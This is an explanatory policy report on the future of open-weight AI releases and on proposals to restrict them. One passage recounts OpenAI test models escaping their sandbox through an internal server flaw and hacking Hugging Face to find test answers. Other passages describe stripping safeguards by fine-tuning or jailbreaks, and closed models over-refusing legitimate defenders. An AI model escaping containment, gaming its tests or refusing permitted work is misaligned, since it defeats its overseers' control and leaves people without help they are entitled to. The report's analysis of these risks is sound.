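# How long frontier AI models can still be released with open weights, and what would end it

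## What an open-weight release is, and what could end such releases

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The best-known AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are closed, meaning the company keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send their requests there. Open-weight models have stayed close behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the best closed models less than a year ahead. Hugging Face, the website where developers usually publish their weights, has since put the lag at two to five months, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* page.

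The frontier consists of the most capable AI models, and a near-frontier model is at most about a year behind them. Such models will be released with open weights only as long as someone is able, willing and permitted to publish them. This report calls that period the release window.

### Weights, licences and fine-tuning

A language model is a large network of simple calculations. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. During training, a computer shows the network enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. *The Rise of Open Weights*, by the software consultancy Scott Logic, explains that running the trained model takes only the weights and a description of the network's layout, and that each use costs many orders of magnitude less than training did. Anyone who has the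 weights file therefore has nearly everything the training budget paid for.

Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and the freedom to use, study, modify and share it. Most AI developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, so outsiders can't rebuild the model or check what went into it. Bengio and colleagues describe increasing levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use, through chat apps and programming interfaces, to downloadable weights and then to weights, code and data. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are at the downloadable-weights level.

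Licences also differ. DeepSeek publishes its V4.1 Flash under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with almost no conditions. Mistral, the leading French developer, lets people retrain its Large 4 and use it commercially, but anyone who wants to sell access to the model needs a separate agreement, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Moonshot AI of Beijing asks for such an agreement only from hosting companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Such terms can work against a large company that a developer can find and sue, but they do much less to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly forbade.

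Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small dataset to change what it does. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the model refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. Perplexity, an American search company, fine-tuned the published weights to remove or reduce the censorship. Scott Logic lists easy modification among the freedoms that open weights lack, which seems wrong because it also describes what Perplexity did. Some closed providers also sell fine-tuning, but they run it on their own machines and can refuse a job.

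The procedure that removed the censorship also removes safeguards. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with malware, for example, someone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. A model's tamper resistance is how much effort this takes, and Bengio and colleagues judge it low for current open-weight models. Safeguards can also be weakened by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning had this effect and standard tests often missed the change. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but that figure applies to the model as released and may not hold for modified copies.

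### Why nobody can recall a published model or watch its use

In February 2023 Meta gave academics access to the weights of LLaMA, a large language model. The weights leaked a week later, and Meta had no way to get them back. Hobbyists soon ran the model on an ordinary MacBook, and other developers trained it further on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations to make a chatbot called Vicuna.

A company can withdraw a closed model after release. In June 2026, Dawn reported, the US government ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Screening every user looked too complicated, so the company took both models offline for everyone. A developer can't withdraw published weights this way. Hugging Face can delete a file from its site, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere. Flaws are also harder to fix in open models.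 A closed provider can fix a flaw once for every customer, while the developer of an open model can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it.

Developers also cannot monitor an open-weight model that runs on the user's own hardware, whereas a closed provider sees incoming requests and can suspend accounts. This privacy is a large part of the attraction for a hospital with patient records, but a developer cannot offer it to the hospital and withhold it from a criminal who has the same weights.

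In practice, the size of the biggest models limits who can run them. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the file is 5.6 terabytes, and compressing it to half a byte per parameter still leaves 1.4 terabytes. The Chinese technology site IT之家 concludes in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has essentially no chance of running it. Most people will probably use such a model through a hosting company, which can keep logs and refuse customers. That makes hosting a chokepoint, a place in the supply chain where a government can enforce a rule. Such a rule would stop careless users more than determined ones, because a well-funded group can buy or rent servers and run the model itself.

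### Marginal risk

A model that can help with a cyberattack sounds alarming, but an attacker may already have had the same help from elsewhere. Marginal risk is the part that a release adds. Bengio and colleagues define it as the risk to society that would not exist without the release, over and above what "existing models or other technologies" already pose. In symbols:

$$\text{marginal risk} = R(\text{world with the release}) - R(\text{world without it})$$

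Nobody can observe the second term, and estimates of it depend heavily on which models and tests are used, as Kimi K3.1 Pro shows. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the model's training data, a practice known as data filtering. Metro Libre reports that the published version solves 81% of the problems in xdev-bench-hard, Moonshot's in-house cyber test, against 90.5% for an unrestricted version. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, which Mistral includes in its charts of open-weight rivals, scores 85.7% on the same test, according to results reprinted by IT之家. By this measure, K3.1 Pro gave attackers nothing new. On another test, ExploitBench, K3.1 Pro scores 74.7 and GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores 54.4, which looks like a real improvement (DeepSeek's model has no score there). OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scores 100, so if "existing models" includes Astra, K3.1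 Pro again adds nothing, although OpenAI can monitor Astra's users and cut them off. Most of these numbers come from Moonshot itself, and test scores are only a rough measure of harm.

Bengio and colleagues warn of a second difficulty with the definition, which is that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases into a large one, even if each looks acceptable alone. This happens because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If, for example, each new model raised the yearly chance of some disaster by ten per cent of its previous value, a reviewer who looked at one release at a time might reasonably approve each one. After ten releases the chance would have grown by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, although no reviewer had approved an increase of that size. A rule that relies on marginal risk therefore also needs a fixed reference point or a limit on the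 total risk.

### Who publishes strong open weights in late 2026

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* described the company's newest model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3 and promised the weights by 4 November. The weights appeared on Hugging Face as promised, TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). DeepSeek (2026) calls V4.1 Flash the smallest member of a new family and plans to release a larger V4.1 Pro. The Straits Times covered a minor update on 17 October in *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. GLM-5.3 is listed in Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of 817 open-weight models from 270 organisations. The electronics maker Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6 series in September, SiliconANGLE reported that month.

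Fewer open-weight models come from outside China. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates that release to the end of October, after three weeks of extra training. Meta's Muse Glimmer is deliberately small. It runs on a home computer with one graphics card, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026). OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, its first open weights since GPT-2 in 2019, are more than a year old.

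| Developer | Model | Weights published | Size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4–5 November 2026 | 2.8 trillion, about 104 billion active |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Large 4 | 29 October 2026 | about 1 trillion, about 52 billion active |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4.1 Flash | 10 September 2026 | 552 billion, 8 billion active for input and 16 billion for output |
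| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 | 4 September 2026 | no confirmed figure |
| Xiaomi (China) | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September 2026 | no confirmed figure |
| Meta (US) | Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | no confirmed figure; fits one graphics card |
| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | about 120 billion and 20 billion |

Moonshot AI's own results place the top model on this list, K3.1 Pro, closer to the frontier than the Agent Arena ranking does. Moonshot reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, above GPT-6 Astra and just below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Agent Arena, which draws on real users' working sessions, ranks it first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall. The Agent Arena result is probably the better guide to ordinary use, since Moonshot played no part in choosing the tasks.

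### Training compute

The word "active" in the table comes from a design called mixture of experts. Mistral Large 4 contains 128 specialised sub-networks, or experts, and each step of calculation uses four of them plus one that is always on. About 52 billion of its trillion parameters are therefore used for each token (a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one). The choice of experts changes from token to token, so the whole file has to stay in memory. This makes these models awkward to host, even though they need relatively little computation per word.

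Active parameters matter because they largely determine the cost of training. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training, and one such operation is a FLOP. The rule of thumb is:

$$\text{training FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Passing a token forward through the network takes two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds about four more.

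If a model with 52 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens (an invented but plausible figure), the rule gives 6 × 52 billion × 20 trillion, or about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Mistakenly using the full trillion parameters would make the answer nineteen times too high.

The rule is getting less exact. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash uses 8 billion parameters on its input and 16 billion on its output, so an outsider has to guess a figure in between and could be off by nearly a factor of two. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts, causes a bigger error. Generating those attempts takes compute that an estimate based on the original training text leaves out. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 plus a great deal of this later training, so such an estimate would give both models the same compute. For both, the rule is better read as a lower bound.

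### Three conditions for the window to stay open

An open-weight release first requires a developer that can afford to build the model. Scott Logic gives outside estimates of about $170 million for the training run of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta published in 2024, and about $490 million for xAI's Grok 4 a year later. A single run is only part of the cost. The well-known $5 million figure for DeepSeek's R1 covered one run and left out the hardware and earlier experiments. The developer then has to earn the money back on a product that it gives away, which is why Moonshot's and Mistral's licences make large hosting companies pay.

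The developer must also judge the model safe enough to publish. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 over fears of misuse and released it in stages over nine months, though it had only 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the models to be harmful and reported that they stayed below its high-capability level. A danger threshold is a stated level like this, above which a developer or a government demands stronger safeguards. There is no common threshold. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier, news.at reports, and it published the weights after adjusting the safeguards.

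The law also has to allow an open-weight release. The American order of June 2026 applied to closed models, but some of the experts in Dawn's report expect limits to extend to open models as those improve. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania argues in the report that China would not want models as strong as Mythos released openly either, and Chinese draft rules already exist.

A developer will release near-frontier weights only if it meets all three of these conditions at the same time. A company with the money and the legal right to publish still won't do so if it thinks the model is too dangerous. One developer that meets all three is enough for releases to continue worldwide. But releases would stop if American companies could afford a near-frontier model and chose to keep it closed, Chinese companies were willing to publish and their government forbade it, and Mistral was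 willing and free to publish but short of money, even though each condition would still hold for some developer.

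## The case for stopping open releases above a danger threshold

Some people who would keep most open-weight models legal would still forbid a developer to publish a sufficiently dangerous one. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, puts this view most plainly. He teaches technology policy at Georgetown University and thinks a general ban on open models is a terrible idea. But he wants a mandatory safety review for open and closed models alike, and a ban on any model that fails it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

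1. Anyone who has a model's weights can strip out its safeguards.
2. The developer cannot withdraw the model or repair the copies.
3. A single release reaches every attacker who wants the model.
4. So if a closed model is dangerous enough to need monitoring and access controls, nobody should publish the weights of an equally dangerous one, because publication removes those controls.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

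Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes close to this view without quite stating it. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory testing before release. But in a post on Anthropic's website in late July 2026, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also saw no safety benefit in stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks.

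Two documents from June propose letting the government act against models that do badly in such tests. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models with aircraft and argues that the government should be able to block or reverse an unsafe release. Anthropic (2026) turned this into a legislative proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test their models for help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. If the tests or an independent evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, a government agency could seek to fine the developer or prohibit its further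 deployments. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict access to models already in use.

Neither June document mentions open weights, so a bar on publication is an inference from reading them together with the July post. The framework as drafted would work badly for open models because the agency acts after it finds a violation, and by then the weights may already be on thousands of computers. An open-weight version of the rule would have to require the evaluator's verdict before publication.

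The size test is another weakness. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, passes 10²⁵ FLOP after about 16 trillion training tokens, so the largest open models probably meet the compute condition. Their developers would still be exempt if their revenue and research budgets fell below the limits. This exemption is reasonable for a closed model with few customers, but a small company's open weights can spread as widely as a large one's. The framework suggests later replacing the compute threshold with one based on capabilities, which would help only if the financial test were also removed.

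OpenAI's written position supports mandatory testing but stops short of calling for an end to open releases above a danger threshold. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes eventually requiring the most capable models to be evaluated before public release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. Under these rules, a company could receive an alarming evaluation, publish its response and upload the weights the next day. An OpenAI spokesperson said that openness belongs within a national framework, but the company had not explained how that would work, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

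### Stripping the safeguards

Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites research from May 2026 in which removing an open model's safeguards was quick and easy, and MacCarthy says that it sometimes takes minutes. MacCarthy also describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, but MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer would have worked in a laboratory. The test therefore shows that the model didn't refuse, but gives little evidence of how dangerous it was.

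Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. The testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards without changing its weights. The result is evidence that one Chinese model had weak safeguards even before anyone modified it. It doesn't measure the risk added by releasing weights openly, because users could still remove an open model's refusals by fine-tuning it, even if it did well on this test.

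Teaching a model knowledge it never learned is probably harder than removing its refusals. Moonshot's data filtering relies on this, and Amodei's post mentions promising research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" that could make open models safer. If such methods work, some very capable models could be safe to publish. A fair test would therefore measure what a model can do after a skilled team has tried to undo its protections. Under the Anthropic framework, models are instead judged as deployed, with their safeguards active. For open weights, this would give credit for protections that any user can delete.

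### The cost of having no recall

A regulator can tolerate some mistakes with closed models. Suppose a review misses a dangerous ability and researchers discover it two months after release. The provider of a closed model can then disable the ability, ending the misuse after two months. If the weights were published, the misuse continues for as long as the ability is useful to attackers.

This argument overstates the harm from a mistaken release by making it look almost unlimited. If another developer would have published a comparable model five months later anyway, the mistake brought the danger forward by five months. The case for stopping releases therefore depends on a rule that also binds the next developer. Amodei accepts this, and writes that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because China would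 benefit too.

Keeping a model's weights closed for even a few months can be valuable if defenders use the time. Anthropic gave selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and its *2028* paper reports that Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox that month than in all of 2025. If Anthropic had published the weights instead, attackers could have started looking for the same bugs as soon as defenders did.

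### Attackers and defenders get the same model

Open releases are available to defenders as well as attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face. Uren recounts that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran Z.ai's open GLM 5.2 on its own hardware, which helped it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when the work would usually take days.

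Hugging Face's experience is a strong argument against a low threshold. A high threshold might have allowed GLM 5.2's open release, since Uren did not think open models could yet carry out a hack like the one that model helped investigate.

Amodei worries that attackers will have a much larger advantage in biology. He fears that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He draws a comparison with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. Nobody can get a vaccine to everyone in a day, the way a software company can send a patch to all its customers. Amodei presents this as a worry for testing to settle, not as an established result. If he is right, the case for a threshold is much stronger for biological weapons than for hacking, and a government would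 have reason to set a separate threshold for each.

### From controls on closed models to a bar on publication

The conclusion can be written as an inequality. Let L be the highest risk that a government will accept. A closed model is over the danger threshold but still allowed on the market when

$$R(\text{with controls}) \le L < R(\text{without controls})$$

If a model's risk stays under the limit only because of its controls, publishing the weights removes those controls and pushes the risk over the limit. This argument is valid if the same limit applies to open and closed models. A defender of open releases could reply that privacy, lower prices and independent research justify a higher limit for open models. That seems reasonable for moderate harms such as more online fraud, but much less so for a pandemic.

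Rules on theft support the same conclusion. Anthropic's framework would require developers to protect their weights from theft and report any theft to the government within 15 days. It would be strange for a law to treat the theft of a model's weights as an emergency while letting the developer release the same weights to everyone.

### Jailbreaks, distillation and existing substitutes

Closed models are not secure either. MacCarthy concedes that fine-tuning can remove their safety features, as can distillation (training one model on another's outputs). He replies that this is no reason to leave safeguards out, which is true but doesn't explain why removable safeguards should count against open models in particular. A better reply is that the provider of a closed model can block a jailbreak and close the account, so the attacker has to start again, while someone who removes an open model's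 safeguards can keep the modified model for good and pass it on.

Distillation is the harder problem. Amodei writes that it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. If so, dangerous abilities can spread from closed models to open ones even when the original developer publishes nothing. This is one reason he combines testing with a crackdown on distillation and tighter controls on chips. The crackdown may achieve less than he hopes. Uren reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance. Ball's doubt is more credible because OpenAI has itself complained about distillation.

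Another objection is that a threshold is based on what a model can do, while the marginal risk of releasing it depends on what attackers already have. If a comparable open model is already available, banning a second one mostly punishes its developer. A government could answer this by setting the threshold above the strongest open model available, since the only substitutes for a model past that point are closed models, whose providers can watch for misuse. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk leaves some room to consider what attackers already have, because it covers only models that "materially contribute" to significant death, injury or damage.

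But if the threshold rises with every open release, risk can build up in small steps. A fixed threshold loses most of its value once any developer publishes a model above it, so the policy has to be in force before that happens. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* says that calls to restrict Chinese open models typically cite security threats with little or no evidence. This objection is weaker against Amodei's proposal, under which testing would supply the evidence for each model.

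### The charge of commercial self-interest

Cheap open models threaten the business of Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture here means shaping regulation to a company's own advantage, through rules that only the largest developers could easily follow. In August 2026 Sacks warned of a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that issue driving licences, where models would wait for approval while China carried on.

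Amodei answered Sacks's charge by saying that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, and that he wants to leave room for open-weight models (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). The framework's exemptions support him, but they would also let a small developer publish a dangerous model, so the best defence against the charge weakens the safety case.

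The exemptions don't help open-weight developers large enough to fall under the rule. If a closed model crosses the threshold, its developer can add monitoring and keep selling it, but an open-weight developer has to give up the release. Even a neutral rule would therefore favour Anthropic's business model, and Amodei's reply doesn't really address this.

The evidence of private lobbying is thinner. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, but names no source for the claim. Uren repeats a claim that leading labs or their allies ask for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months, which Axios attributed to one unnamed person "close to the Trump administration". Public filings don't settle the matter. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI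 in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) lists national security and export controls among Anthropic's lobbying topics, but these may or may not include open weights.

OpenAI's public position has been mixed. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) quotes one of its executives warning of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. Soon afterwards, the company became a late signatory to an industry letter against restrictions on open weights, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta*. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. If the lobbying reports are accurate, Anthropic may have been asking in private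 for the action against distillation that it supports in public, but OpenAI's signature would be harder to explain.

The other side has money at stake too. The Decoder points out that most of the letter's large backers have business interests in open models, and that Microsoft and Google sell access to them. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* raises questions about Sacks's investments, although he and his firm say they have sold large parts of their AI holdings. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official quoted in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, called the dispute a "cage fight" that is mostly about money and market power. He may well be right, but a government can't judge from the companies' motives whether a particular model would help someone make a virus. Those motives are still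 a reason to keep developers from choosing their own evaluators. Anthropic's framework would exclude evaluators with a financial stake in the developer, and it suggests assigning highly rated ones at random in the most serious cases.

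## The case for keeping open releases legal and frequent

The broadest statement of the opposite view is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published on 24 July. Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 eight days earlier, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. Nearly 200 startups had already written to the president against such a ban, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. OpenAI and Google soon signed the larger companies' letter, which had 77 signatories by 28 July. Microsoft's copy lists about 270 names, including Amazon's.

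The signatories want the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They defend distillation as a normal technique and would deal with unlawful copying through narrower rules. They admit that developers can't control weights once they are published. But they don't explain when a restriction would stop being premature, so a company could sign the letter and still accept a ban on a model that helps people make viruses.

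### What each side stands to gain

Many of the signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. OpenAI and Anthropic are large Nvidia customers and want to depend less on the company, Forlini points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Replit builds its coding service on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini that Chinese competition could bring welcome price pressure. Forlini suspects that OpenAI mainly wants to keep the government from deciding which models it may sell.

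Anthropic has at least as much at stake. Axios reports that its business customers keep paying premium prices and that it is preparing a stock-market listing that could value it above its May valuation of $965 billion. Amodei writes in Anthropic's July post that protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal. Google and OpenAI depend on the same closed business model and signed the letter anyway, so commercial interest doesn't fully predict a company's position. Signing required little of them, though, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish a model.

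### Competition and price

Open models push prices down because anyone with the hardware can host them. If one hosting company charges too much, a customer can get the same model from another, and closed providers have to compete with the resulting price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding cost about $10 on a leading American model and under 50 cents on DeepSeek.

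Customers respond to such differences. *State of AI* (2026), a study of the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that Chinese open models' share of weekly usage rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Developers go to OpenRouter to choose between models, so the share in the wider economy is probably lower. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites research by Demirer and colleagues in which the market shares of open and closed models in one marketplace changed with their relative prices and capabilities.

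The evidence that closed providers cut their prices in response is weaker. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the cheapest models at each level of performance on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Prices fell slightly faster for closed models than for open ones, and closed models scoring between 40% and 60% had a sudden price drop that open models did not. Cheaper computing should have lowered prices for both groups, so closed providers may have accepted thinner margins to keep their customers.

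Dean Ball of OpenAI objects that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment at the frontier. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026), who works for the International Center for Law and Economics, replies that free Linux copied many functions of Windows and macOS and then became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing. Stout adds that free substitutes are little threat if customers still want to pay for frontier models. The Linux comparison is imperfect because, as Artzi notes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, open-source software relies on contributed labour, while training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy. Ball's objection is also odd from a safety standpoint, since less investment would delay dangerous closed models too.

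A better objection is that most of the savings don't require open models at the frontier. The letter itself recommends keeping frontier-scale models for "genuine frontier problems" and using efficient, specialised ones for everything else. If customers follow that advice, they would keep most of the savings under a rule that only stopped the publication of models above a high danger threshold.

### Models that defenders can run themselves

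The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI whatever the law says, and that defenders therefore need models of comparable capability. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is the best example of what can go wrong when defenders depend on closed models.

OpenAI (2026) reports that the attack began while it was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, both with refusals reduced for the test. The test environment had no direct internet access and could only install software through an internal server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, worked their way to a machine with internet access, and targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of the test answers. They used a malicious dataset to run their own code on a Hugging Face machine that processes data, then collected credentials and spread through several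 groups of servers over a weekend.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intrusion was flagged by the company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. The investigators first turned to closed frontier models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish the investigators from attackers. Brookings quotes a later account in which Hugging Face named Claude Opus and Fable as the models that refused much of the work.

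The team switched to GLM-5.2 and used it on more than 17,000 logged events to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own hardware, neither the attacker's data nor the credentials it referred to left the company's systems.

Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the post-mortem, writes for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that the logs contained the agents' own monologues and stray benchmark code. Even with GLM-5.2, the team couldn't distinguish that code from real rootkits (malware that hides an intruder's presence), so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

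Closed models also refuse defenders in less dramatic circumstances. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 real examples from a college cyber defence competition. The models refused requests with security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attack) and 34.3% of requests for malware analysis.

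Closed providers can fix some of this by checking who their customers are. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Lee still advises companies to test an open-weight model before they need it, because he doesn't consider an exception process a real fallback. Trusted access also doesn't solve the privacy problem, because the data still goes to the provider. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) points out that users who run a model privately avoid the provider's fees but have to handle the computing, engineering and checking of results themselves.

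The bigger problem with the example is that GLM-5.2 only had to analyse an attack, so its usefulness doesn't show that a much stronger model, able to carry out such an attack, would be safe to publish. The incident also weakens the claim that defenders need capabilities comparable to the attackers'. The attackers were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger prototype, and a less capable open model was good enough to investigate the break-in, though preventing it might have taken a better one.

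Stout argues that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, while open models running locally could cheaply handle cybersecurity tasks such as spotting phishing and reviewing logs. But these tasks probably don't need a frontier model. If defenders can usually manage with a model some months behind the frontier, delaying the strongest open releases wouldn't hurt them much.

### Power in a few hands

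When a few companies control the best models, everyone else depends on their prices, terms and continued permission. Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who used to lead public policy at Stability AI, calls this "digital feudalism" in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He saw OpenAI and Meta both settling on publishing models behind the frontier and keeping their best ones closed. A business that rents a closed model can't inspect it and has to trust the provider's promises about privacy. With the weights, it can test the model for hidden faults and adapt it to its own work. Brooks counted 160,000 published variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

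The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly access to a closed model can disappear. According to *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline worldwide for 18 days. A company that had built its product on Fable would have needed a replacement at once, while one running an open model on its own servers could have carried on. For the second company, the main benefit of an open model is that it has no off switch, which opponents of open releases consider a danger.

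Publishing weights spreads the use of a model much further than the ability to make one. Brooks concedes that frontier models need immense capital, that only a few firms may be able to build them, and that those firms may share them only for a time. A company that relies on Moonshot can keep using its current model indefinitely but still depends on Moonshot for the next one.

Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei rejects as false the choice between regulation that concentrates power and wide distribution of AI, including through open models. He has a point, because governments can also use competition law against dominant companies without anyone publishing a dangerous model. But the provider of a closed model can still cut users off, and competition law wouldn't have prevented the June shutdown.

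### Development that moves abroad

R Street argues that restricting a model doesn't restrict the capability. Within weeks of Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle reached comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models in parallel. The firms had an advantage, because a program's bugs are easier to find once someone has announced that serious ones exist. Their results still suggest that a determined group can partly make up for a weaker model with more effort.

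R Street also thinks that restrictions send customers to Chinese developers. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the American order, and its founder publicly lamented the sudden restriction of frontier models. But R Street gives no figures for customers who switched because of the shutdown. Chinese models were gaining users on OpenRouter well before it, so price probably explains much of the shift.

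Export controls can also speed up the development they are meant to slow. Stout cites research by Ernest Liu and colleagues on a 2007 American rule that restricted sales of certain technologies to China. The rule reduced imports at first, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in those technologies. Brookings similarly argues that high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars raised prices and reduced innovation in the United States, while Chinese manufacturers took over markets elsewhere.

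These are good arguments against banning American businesses from using Chinese models, a ban Amodei also opposes. They are much weaker when an American developer is the first to reach a dangerous capability. If that developer publishes its weights, it gives foreign companies and attackers something they could not yet get elsewhere. Stout accepts that export controls can buy time. R Street also expects that Beijing may restrict overseas access to China's best models. If both countries' limits held, development would have fewer places to move to. R Street concludes instead that Beijing's restrictions would make an American supply of open models matter even more.

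Stout would rather have AI companies police access to their own services. The White House accuses Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through covert, large-scale use of the model, and Stout thinks Anthropic was in the best position to notice this. Policing access is a sensible response to distillation, but it does nothing to prevent the misuse of published weights.

### The burden of proof

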